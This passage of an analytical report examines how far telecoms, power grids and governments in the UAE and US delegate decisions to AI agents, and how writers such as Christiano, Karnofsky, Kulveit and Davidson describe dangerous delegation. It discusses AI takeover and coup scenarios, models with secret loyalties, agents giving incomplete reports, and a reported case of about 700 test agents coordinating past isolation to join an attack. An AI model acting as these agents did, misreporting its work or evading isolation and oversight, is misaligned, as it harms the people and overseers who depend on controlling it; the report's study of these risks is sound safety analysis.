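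A Level 4 rating usually applies to one job in one part of a network. In June 2026 the Australian operator NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson earned the country's first Level 4 validation, for managing a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts wireless broadband. According to Telecoms Tech News, the system uses an AI agent to turn a goal into tasks, predict when service will get worse, find the cause and carry out a fix, which is automatically reversed if needed. The standard procedure requires no human intervention.

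This is real delegation to an agent, but of a narrow job where the system can undo its own changes. Some people in the industry think the Level 4 label is too generous. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today*, interviewee Di Piazza objects that a company automating one function hasn't reached Level 4.

### Targets and progress

Telecoms operators have set ambitious dates for reaching Level 4 autonomy. *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs* (Serberis, 2024) lists fourteen that intended to reach it in some of their operations by 2025. *Introducing TM Forum’s Autonomous Network Mission* (Boasman-Patel) reports that more than 70 operators and partner companies committed to Level 4 in key areas by 2025–2027. By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, according to Telecoms Tech News, and 81% of operators were aiming for Level 4 or above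 by 2030.

Progress across whole networks has been much slower. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* describes a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, published in March 2026. Of those surveyed, 21% said their company operated at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. That share would reach half in 2040 if it kept rising by two percentage points a year, or in late 2034 if it kept growing by the same proportion each year.

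Both dates are very rough, because a two-point rise in a survey this small could easily be chance. Even so, they are far later than operators expected in the IBM survey, where 65% thought they would be at Level 3 or above by 2028.

Survey results also differ on where operators are now. A study by the consultancy Accenture, cited by Fierce Network, put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, compared with 38% in the IBM survey. Only 22% in Accenture's study expected to reach Level 4 by 2030. TM Forum's figure of 81% may be higher partly because it reflects what companies aim for rather than what they expect. The scale is also a problem, because TM Forum found its own assessment tool too subjective.

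Some operators may deliberately stop at Level 3. The IBM Institute for Business Value reports that many parts of networks stay there because problems with data or regulation outweigh the extra return from Level 4. Roberto Kung, an executive at the French operator Orange, told its researchers that it "doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere". Higher levels don't necessarily depend on agents. Only 35% of executives called generative and agentic AI critical to their plans for autonomous networks, while 55% said this of cloud infrastructure.

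Some large operators may have already handed over a lot of work to automated systems. Fierce Network reported that T-Mobile's autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. Approving them all at the loan officer's pace of 29 seconds each would have taken about 242 hours, so people probably didn't review them one by one. It is unclear whether agents or older optimisation software chose the adjustments.

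China Mobile says reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres cut the staff needed for back-office operations and maintenance by more than 30%. If those employees have left, the company would find it harder to have people do the work again.

### Gartner's prediction of a shutdown

Gartner (2026) predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. As with its 15% forecast, its press release doesn't explain how it arrived at the prediction, but it describes how a shutdown could happen. An engineer makes a small mistake, such as a misplaced decimal or a flawed update, in a model that helps to balance a power grid. The model misclassifies demand as instability and cuts off whole regions to protect the grid. Relays already disconnect customers when the frequency they measure falls below a set value, but a model that acts on predictions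 could disconnect customers while the grid is healthy.

Gartner's prediction assumes that AI can act without an engineer's approval. If an engineer had to approve each disconnection, the same mistake would produce bad advice, which the engineer could reject. Yet Gartner gives no figure for how much control grid companies have handed to AI, or will have by 2028.

The prediction could also come true with very little delegation, because it needs only one shutdown in one country. If each of the G20's 19 member countries had an independent 3.6% chance of such a shutdown over the whole period, the chance of at least one would be about 50%. The prediction could even come true without an agent, because a forecasting model connected directly to the grid's switches could do the same damage.

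Gartner recommends a secure "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use, so that people keep ultimate control even when a system runs autonomously. It also advises companies to test changes on a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the real system), monitor the AI in real time and make sure they can reverse any change to it.

An override would limit the damage but might not prevent a blackout. If a model cut off power to a region within seconds, engineers would probably reach the override only after the blackout had started. They would then have to run the grid without the model and communicate with power stations and repair crews, perhaps over telecoms networks that had also lost power. Sharma and Pursiainen note that failures in electricity and communications often spread to other infrastructure.

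### What security agencies advise

In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries, including America's CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the systems that control physical equipment such as dams and wastewater plants. The paper describes two typical uses of AI. Predictive models run close to the equipment, where they detect anomalies, and some controllers use small ones to balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. Language models and agents usually run in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the control network.

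The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to make sure they can switch any process that uses AI back to ordinary automation or manual control. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which would make Gartner's override less useful.

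On 1 May 2026 six agencies from five of those countries published stricter advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. They said a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies allowed for giving agents more independence in stages. In August ASD's ACSC again recommended keeping a human in the loop, after an incident that it linked to the risk of agents taking unintended shortcuts.

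The May guidance also states that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. It gives no figures, and its examples are invented scenarios about office systems, such as an agent that approves purchases. The statement could therefore refer to agents that schedule repairs or to agents that open valves.

If water companies follow the advice, they will let agents do paperwork long before they let them control pumps. European law allows more delegation than the advice does. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the EU's AI Act classes AI safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply as high-risk but doesn't prohibit full automation. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them.

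### Are agents operating networks or only advising?

Agents have started to operate parts of telecoms networks. But Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus tracked 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from handling exceptions.

There is less evidence for power and water, and most of it concerns AI that predicts or advises. CISA's examples of AI in supervisory control systems are early warnings of equipment faults, maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators. Sharma and Pursiainen's examples for these sectors are mainly robots and drones that inspect pipes, dams and transmission towers. Neither source includes a count of companies using AI in these ways, so some companies may already delegate more to AI than these examples suggest.

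Control-room records could show when this changes, if companies logged their decisions as a bank could log its loans and counted agents' actions separately from those that follow fixed rules. A grid company whose agents issued half of its five-minute dispatch instructions without approval would have delegated far more to AI than one whose relays, which follow fixed rules, had acted a million times. A grid company could also switch its agents off for a day when demand is low, to see whether its engineers can still run the grid without them. In telecoms, the records to watch are those of exceptions, because an operator that let agents handle exceptions alone would be trusting them in situations that its tests might not have covered.

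## Delegation in government

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* calls this one of the boldest public-sector AI commitments in the world. The target concerns civil services, not armed forces, as do Gartner's predictions about governments and the published figures for American agencies.

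### What the UAE has promised

The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the government would use agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he added that AI can already carry out a series of actions without human intervention. Taken literally, his words mean that by April 2028 agents would decide many cases that officials decide now. But he also described AI as a partner that would "support decisions", which could just mean that it would advise officials. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology.

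On 18 May the cabinet approved a first phase, covering services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that the cabinet also approved training in agentic AI for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Two days later the government launched the first four agents, which all seem mainly to support officials. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that helps purchasing teams, one that checks tax data, one that finds information for customer-service staff and one that manages IT services.

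Most of the work since then has been preparation. *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes a first phase of building skills, surveying services and setting priorities, with projects to launch in the next. Half of federal employees had completed their training by October, and the training is due to finish by August 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). In November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, where ministries can build and run agents. Two days later, 17 technology partners joined the platform, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

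The most visible project is Mira, a "concierge" agent that will let people request government services in their own words. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives its launch date as March 2027, 13 months before the deadline.

The official description of the target also changed during 2026. The May wording in this table comes from Gulf News' *Sheikh Mohammed reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*:

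| Month | What the government would convert | What it would convert it to |
|---|---|---|
| April | 50% of sectors and services | Agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making" |
| May | 50% of processes and services | Models capable of "making decisions independently" |
| November | 50% of operations, services and procedures | "models supported by Agentic AI" |

A ministry could meet the November version by giving its officials an agent that drafts their decisions. It is hard to tell whether the government has lowered its ambition, because some of the difference may come from translation. The Arabic headline of Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية من مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) calls the project "assistant AI", which suggests less independence than the English word "agentic".

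### How the UAE could reach 50%

In its official announcements, the government doesn't explain how it will calculate the 50%. It doesn't say whether a service counts when an agent decides every case, decides some of them, or only fills in a form. It also doesn't report how many services it has converted so far.

Counting services could give a very different result from counting cases. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the government had 1,633 digital services and completed over 308 million digital transactions in the past year. In an invented example, the busiest 10% of services handle 80% of transactions. If the government converted only those services, agents would handle most transactions, but the government would fall far short of its target of 50% of services. If it instead converted half of all services, drawn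 evenly from the quieter 90%, it would meet the target with agents handling only about 11% of transactions.

Ministries will also have some say in what counts as an agent. Al Hammadi, in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*, describes a self-assessment based on "technical and operational criteria", but doesn't list them. Each ministry's team also sets its own targets and indicators. A minister whose performance review depends on fast adoption has a reason to count more systems as agents.

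In Computer Weekly, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, calls 50% achievable if it means AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones with many users. He thinks concerns about trust and accountability still prevent full autonomy in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of IDC expects the redesign of policies and processes to take several years, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about electrification.

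### Where the UAE would keep people in charge

In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, explained why the government had chosen 50%. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that officials reviewed every service and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. They considered the risk of a mistake too high in the other 30%. To convert half of all services, the government would have to convert about 71% of the suitable ones.

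Al Olama also said that no agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood, and gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task. This rule would prevent a lot of delegation if officials applied it strictly. Yet The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that Mira will initially focus on services including work permits, and a foreign worker who loses a permit may lose their job. The government could reconcile this with the rule by letting agents approve straightforward renewals and leaving every refusal to an official, or Mira might only prepare the application.

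A guide for designing these services, published in August, requires an agent to get the customer's approval before every action. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) adds that customers must be able to object, and that the agent should pass exceptional cases to an employee. The customer's approval doesn't replace an official's, however. A woman who tells Mira to renew her passport has approved the application, but an agent might still decide whether the state grants it.

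The cabinet gets advice from its Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 assistants that analyse policies and laws and make recommendations to ministers, who still make the decisions. In the *AI 2027* scenario, officials come to depend on such advice before AI has any formal authority over them.

### Gartner's two predictions

Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. It also predicts that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explainable AI, whose reasons people can inspect and challenge, and a human in the loop for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens.

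These predictions are compatible because Gartner describes people keeping authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, which leaves the ordinary cases to agents. They would conflict under the strict meaning of "human in the loop", because an official would have to approve each decision that agents were supposed to automate.

For example, a city might receive 1,000 applications a day for parking permits. Its agent passes 50 unusual or high-risk ones to an official and decides the other 950. Twenty of the 950 applicants appeal, and the official reviews their cases too. The city would fit both of Gartner's predictions, although the official would have reviewed only 7% of the applications.

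How much authority the official has depends on who decides which cases are exceptions. If the agent decides, it can misinterpret a case and fail to pass it on, and the official may never find out. Appeals might reveal permits that were wrongly refused, but not those wrongly granted, because the recipients won't complain.

The two predictions are also about different things. The 80% is the share of governments that use agents, while the 70% is the share of agencies that have a rule, whether or not their staff have time to follow it. Even if the 70% prediction comes true, 30% of agencies might have no such rule.

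Gartner doesn't explain how it reached either figure. Its press release cites a survey of 138 people in government organisations, in which 41% named disconnected strategies and 31% named old systems as key obstacles to adopting digital technology. If anything, those answers are a reason to expect slower adoption.

### What American agencies report

The US government published its annual list of AI uses for 2025 in April 2026. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses in 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70%, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024, so the two publications must have used different counts for that year.

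Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research and development projects. FedScoop also notes that most listed uses were still in pilots or earlier stages, and that agencies had retired about 9% of them. The list leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community.

The total is also a poor guide to the number of agents. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report many uses of ordinary commercial AI products together, so an agent that comes with an agency's office software might never get its own entry.

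In a survey reported by ExecutiveGov (2026), 15% of federal technology executives said they had already deployed AI agents, and 53% said they were exploring or piloting them. ServiceNow, which sells software for building and managing agents, sponsored the survey, and ExecutiveGov doesn't give the number of respondents.

The agents that ExecutiveGov describes mostly collect information and route requests. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses them to gather information from patients who call its contact centre. The tax agency, the IRS, uses Salesforce's agents to process requests in three offices, including the one that handles appeals. A Salesforce executive said the agents would not pay out money or make final decisions.

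An agency can also reduce human review by deciding that an AI system isn't risky. American agencies must follow minimum safety practices for "high-impact" uses, but FedScoop found that they differ widely in how many such uses they report. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the government's personnel office said AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact. But if an AI system ranks 200 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications, the system has in effect rejected the other 180.

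### The dispute over human review

Some American officials argue that people can't approve everything agents do. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, a security lead and IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left too few people. He wants agents to do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

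Rojas would still limit agents to minimal access, and would let them run without a person only on a network that the department had analysed and could monitor continuously. The weakness of this human-on-the-loop supervision is that agents may report incompletely, as OpenAI's newest models sometimes do when they leave out known obstacles.

Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, had made a similar case in the spring. One of the units he works for handles about 500,000 inspections of trucking companies a year, in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and believes many fraudulent companies go undetected. According to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, Saini said that if humans stay in the loop, "your human will always be your limiting factor".

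Saini's proposal is limited to letting agents make "benign decisions", such as asking a trucking company for its documents. Asking the wrong company would waste an hour of its time, whereas wrongly closing a company down could cause its drivers to lose their jobs. Saini says the government must be able to prove and explain why it made a decision.

Officials elsewhere disagree. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favours keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her department would never take people "out of the equation". FedScoop also reports hesitation at the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement about AI agents.

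Some of this disagreement is about jobs rather than human approval of decisions. Tiffany Swygert, an official at the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, said AI would never replace people because the work is too complex. She could be right even if agents make most of the simple decisions alone, because staff would then spend their time on the difficult ones.

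### How approval turns into sampling

Rojas and Saini describe two halves of the same problem. Rojas has fewer people to review the work, and Saini has more work than people can review. The share of cases that staff can check is:

share reviewed = reviewers × cases each can review in a day ÷ cases arriving in a day

The numbers in this example are invented. At a benefits office, an AI agent assesses applications and 20 officials approve them. A proper review takes 12 minutes, so each official can review 40 applications in an eight-hour day. Applications rise by about 25% a year, while budget cuts reduce the number of officials by about 20% a year.

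| Year | Applications a day | Officials | Share they can review properly | Minutes for each if they review them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 20 | 100% | 12 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 16 | 64% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 13 | 42% | 5 |
| 4 | 1,560 | 10 | 26% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1,950 | 8 | 16% | 2 |

From the second year, the office has to choose between three options. It can let unprocessed applications pile up, but the applicants need the money. It can have officials approve every decision in less and less time, until their approval is barely a check on the agent. Or it can have them review only a sample, but properly, and let the rest take effect without approval. By the fifth year of sampling, the agent makes 84% of the decisions alone, though nobody announced a plan to delegate them.

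Suppose the agent gets 3% of applications wrong, and officials notice every mistake in the cases they review. In the first year they correct all 24 mistakes a day. In the fifth year the agent makes about 59 mistakes a day, and officials who review a random sample catch about 10 of them. If the agent instead sends them the cases it is least sure about, and these include two thirds of its mistakes, they catch 39. They still miss about 20 mistakes that the agent made confidently.

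With 320 random reviews a day, the office would notice within days if the agent's error rate doubled, and could then stop the agent. But sampling is poor protection against rare disasters. If the agent made a ruinous mistake once in 100,000 cases, it would make one about every 51 working days, and officials would see only one in six of these mistakes.

Going back would also be difficult. The office would need 49 trained officials to resume reviewing every application in the fifth year, and it has eight. Its position is similar to that of the committed bank, except that the office got there through a series of annual budgets.

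Better tools could slow the process. If the agent set out its evidence so clearly that a proper review took six minutes, the officials could still check every application in the second year, but only 83% in the third. They would also depend more on the agent's account of the evidence. Caseloads could also grow faster, because Gartner expects 10 billion agents by the end of 2030, and many of them would be able to file applications and appeals for their owners.

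Medicare's fraud checks are a full-scale example of such a system. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the agency that runs Medicare processes 4 million to 5 million claims a day with roughly 500 fraud investigators. Reading every claim would leave each investigator about three seconds per claim. Instead, around 250 AI models look for suspicious billing, and investigators and lawyers spend hours on the riskiest cases. The agency reports a return of $14 for every dollar it spent on fraud prevention in 2024. Investigators could never have checked every claim, so this is an example of successful sampling rather than a decline in human approval.

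An agency's choice of accuracy measure can also hide mistakes. FedTech reports that the VA, which uses an automated system to help process benefit claims, decided 94% of individual issues correctly but only 83% of whole claims. The two figures would be consistent if a typical claim had three issues and mistakes were independent, because 0.94³ is about 0.83. A reviewer who sampled single issues would find a mistake in about one of every 17, even though about one in six veterans would have a mistake somewhere in their claim.

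Evidence that American agencies are moving from approving each AI action to reviewing a sample is still limited. Most of it comes from officials' remarks at conferences, and neither Rojas nor Saini said what share of AI actions staff now review. Staff cuts are also a political choice, which a later government could reverse by hiring more reviewers.

The UAE would face the same shortage even without any cuts. Every federal AI agent must connect to what Al Olama calls a "control tower", which logs its actions and reasoning for audits by people and by other AI systems. If agents handled half of last year's 308 million digital transactions, the control tower would record about 420,000 a day. Reviewing each one for 12 minutes would take about 10,500 people working every day, or one for every eight employees in the training programme. Human auditors would therefore have to check only a sample and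 leave the rest to AI auditors, which might share the blind spots of the agents they check.

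## What levels of delegation writers call dangerous

A danger threshold is the level of delegation at which a writer thinks people could no longer reverse a correlated defection or a gradual loss of control. In four influential arguments, the threshold is a condition rather than a percentage of decisions, tasks or jobs. The four conditions are that people can't contain a failure of the systems they rely on, that AI workers rival humanity in number, that institutions stop needing people, and that nobody is left who could refuse to help seize power.

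### Failures that people can't contain

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that organisations already find it easier to pursue what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, such as less crime. AI widens the gap because it can try far more strategies. For example, a bank might judge its loan agent by how many borrowers miss a payment in the first year, and the agent might learn to offer loans that become unaffordable only in the second. Christiano expects people to correct such mistakes for a while, until the systems become too complex for them to understand.

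Training could also produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers keep the versions that score best, and a system that wanted influence would score well because good results would earn it more responsibility. It would behave helpfully as long as that was the best way to gain influence. Christiano thinks its incentives change once society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". After that, the system might gain more from a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

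He expects the catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, which makes the original shock worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and fail too. People could also lose control without any visible disaster, if military leaders issued an order and the automated forces ignored it.

Christiano's threshold is the point at which people can no longer recover from a joint failure. He mentions companies, law enforcement, government bureaucracies and armies, but doesn't say how much each would have to depend on AI. In the comments on his post, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irreversible, and said the vagueness had lowered his confidence in the scenario. In the same discussion, Christiano called control of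 the military a central example of influence, but he expected people to lose control before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail. He also said his median outcome was that people would avoid the catastrophe.

In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people couldn't reverse the change. Once they have delegated all their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and the AI system as a whole is powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. He seems to use the 100 billion as an illustration, not an estimate of the threshold.

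The closest measurable proxy for Christiano's condition is how long critical services would keep running with their AI switched off. A grid company that can run for a week on its engineers and older software is far from meeting it, even if agents normally issue all its instructions.

### Enough copies to rival humanity

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems would need numbers, resources and coordination to defeat people, but wouldn't need to be smarter than them. Karnofsky assumes they would coordinate and leaves the question of motive to later essays.

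His numbers come from the gap between the computing power needed to train an AI system and the much smaller amount needed to run it. He takes 10^30 FLOP for training the first system that can do roughly any intellectual job, and 10^14 FLOP a second for running one copy. A developer could then reuse its training hardware to run:

copies for one year = 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 317 million

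That is about 6% of the world's 5 billion or so people of working age. An AI system can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, whereas the average American worker does about 1,800 (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025). On that basis, 317 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.5 billion people. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and pay for more hardware, so their number could soon reach billions.

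Later estimates vary widely. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of its AI by 2030, mainly because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000. They find the upper end more plausible. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects the hardware used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million such copies might do the work of 10 million to 100 million people, if nothing outside the computer slowed them down.

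None of these figures is a threshold. Karnofsky says only that a hostile population of AI systems "in the same ballpark" as humanity's would be a problem for all of civilisation. His argument also doesn't strictly require delegation. He expects companies to use AI throughout the economy and perhaps to let it operate robots and weapons, which would make a takeover easier. But even if people ran only a few copies, a single escaped system could copy itself onto the plentiful computing power left over, and having humans approve decisions such as bank loans would do little to prevent that.

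IDC's forecast of 1 billion agents and Gartner's of 10 billion don't show that Karnofsky's condition will be met, because they include far simpler systems than a copy that can do almost any remote worker's job. A better measure would be the computing power available for running AI divided by the amount one such copy needs, but nobody can calculate that reliably until such a system exists.

### Institutions that no longer need people

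Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control without any AI system turning against them. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.

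If AI did most of the work, households would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. A government that taxed AI profits would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-funded governments do now. It would also need fewer citizens to serve as soldiers and police officers. Any company or country that limited its use of AI would risk losing to a rival that didn't.

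People might hardly notice at first that they were losing power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but make fewer and fewer important decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI would draft, advise on and interpret them. Officials in *AI 2027* similarly keep their formal authority while following Agent-5's proposals.

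Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that approximate delegation. One is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and another is the amount of money AI spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking labour's share of national output and AI's share separately. They don't say what level of any of these would be dangerous, and they list the key thresholds among the questions researchers still need to answer.

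Labour's share of income is the easiest measure to track because governments already publish it, but it could be a poor warning sign. A bank that pays its loan officers to approve an agent's decisions without reading them has the same wage bill as one whose officers make the decisions themselves. Tracking unsupervised spending would show the difference sooner, if banks recorded which payments no person had approved.

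Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, suggests a more concrete condition, that automated industries can together sustain an economy without people. In principle, researchers could check whether automated mines, power stations, chip factories and robot makers can supply one another. Critch also puts a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, but this estimate doesn't indicate how much delegation would be too much.

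*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long halt would give voters and governments time to respond, although companies could keep replacing people with the systems they already had.

### Nobody left to refuse

A person who wants to seize power illegally needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Davidson and colleagues cite this episode and note that soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. They argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people a coup depends on.

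AI systems might be openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, an army facing a powerful rival rushes to buy robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. AI systems might also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its systems build one into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, including some that end up working for the army.

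A coup using military AI could require little delegation. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An army that was 95% human might therefore be vulnerable if the other 5% were robots near the capital that answered to one person. The 5% is only an example, and Davidson and colleagues give no percentage. They recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

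The key measures are the number of armed units that can act without any soldier's consent and the number of people who must agree before those units act. The UAE's 50% target and the list of AI uses in American agencies cover neither, because they exclude the armed forces.

A small group could also gain power by keeping the most capable AI to itself. The group might use that AI to design weapons or take over military systems that others had already automated. In that case, the group's country might have delegated very little when the coup began.

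Better alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI system that reliably obeyed its owner would be ideal for a plotter. Misaligned systems could make the outcome even worse. Davidson and colleagues think a coup might succeed at first and then end with the AI systems seizing power for themselves. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the work, supports this concern by arguing that the plotter would have to trust the AI with the seizure of power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time.

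### Matching the conditions to things people can count

| Argument | What AI would have to take over | Number given | Closest observable quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | So much critical work that people can't recover from a joint failure | None | How long critical services can run without AI |
| Karnofsky | Possibly nothing, if AI systems can get enough computing power | About 300 million copies at the start, but no threshold | Computing power for running AI, divided by the amount per human-level copy |
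| Kulveit and colleagues | The work and decisions that make institutions depend on people | None | Major corporate decisions by AI, unsupervised AI spending, and labour's share of output |
| Davidson and colleagues | Military and government posts whose holders could refuse an order | None, though a few battalions can be enough | Armed units that can act without a soldier's consent |

Most forecasts don't measure the levels of delegation that writers call dangerous. Gartner's prediction that agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions is closest to the corporate measure that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but it includes trivial decisions, and their measure covers only major ones. GATE's measure, the share of tasks automated, is less similar to theirs.

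### Why systems would have to fail together

The danger of correlated defection depends less on the share of decisions that AI makes than on whether the systems fail at the same time. Suppose a country has 100 critical operators, such as banks, power companies and telecoms networks, and can cope if fewer than 30 fail in the same week. If all 100 rely entirely on unrelated agents, each with a 1% chance of failing in any week, an average of one operator fails each week, and the chance of 30 failing together is practically zero.

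Now suppose only 40 operators rely on agents, but all use copies of one model, and the copies have a 1% chance of failing together in any week. The country has delegated less than half as much, yet has a 41% chance of losing all 40 operators at once within a year.

Copies of a model could fail together without communicating, because the same event could trigger the same flaw in all of them. They could also coordinate by exchanging messages, or one failure could cause the next, as in Christiano's cascade.

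Many agents seem to share a few models, since nearly all those Staufer and colleagues catalogued relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Davidson and colleagues report that, as of April 2025, only the developers of those three families had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. They expect the number of leading developers to fall because the cost of building the most advanced models is rising about 2.5-fold a year. The number could also fall if AI that automates AI research lets one company pull far ahead, or if a government merges its country's projects.

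Other trends reduce concentration. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so smaller developers can often match the leaders' models one or two years later. One of those models might be good enough for a bank that only wants to assess loans. Davidson and colleagues also cite a dataset in which the most expensive models came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from over twenty since then. Neither the product catalogue nor the rankings show how many working agents run on each model, so the real concentration could be higher or lower than they suggest.

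There is now one well-documented case of many agents acting together against their developer's wishes. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents under test had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The incident makes Karnofsky's assumption of coordination more plausible than it was in 2022. But these agents were all in one company's security test, not in separate jobs at banks and power companies. About 500 of them didn't join, so even agents from a single developer don't all behave alike. This is only partly reassuring, because in the example above the country is in trouble once 30 of its 100 operators fail.

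### Could variety, checks or manual control prevent it?

One precaution is to buy agents from different suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for critical government systems. If the 40 operators in the example were split equally among four unrelated models, three of the models would have to fail in the same week to bring down 30 operators. The chance of that is about one in 250,000.

Models from different suppliers can still be related, though. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote so much about it that it entered the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, Meta's Llama 3.1 would behave similarly.

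Giving each agent different instructions probably offers less protection. Davidson and colleagues warn that systems with different instructions and further training could all come from one model with a secret loyalty. Even separately built models might share a secret loyalty if the same AI researchers designed them.

Another hope is that AI systems would police each other. Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so reason to prevent one. He compared them to world leaders, who could cause chaos if they all launched coups on the same day but have no way to bind each other to such a plan. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that China's military commanders became warlords around the same time in the early 20th century without any strong agreement. In his view, today's leaders hold back because they wouldn't gain from a coup. Ngo thought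 coordination would be difficult if each AI system had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

Karnofsky thinks a balance of power wouldn't help if the AI systems on every side preferred to cooperate with each other against people. Christiano is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks building AI that protects people from other AI is far easier than solving the whole alignment problem, although he expects such defences to break down eventually.

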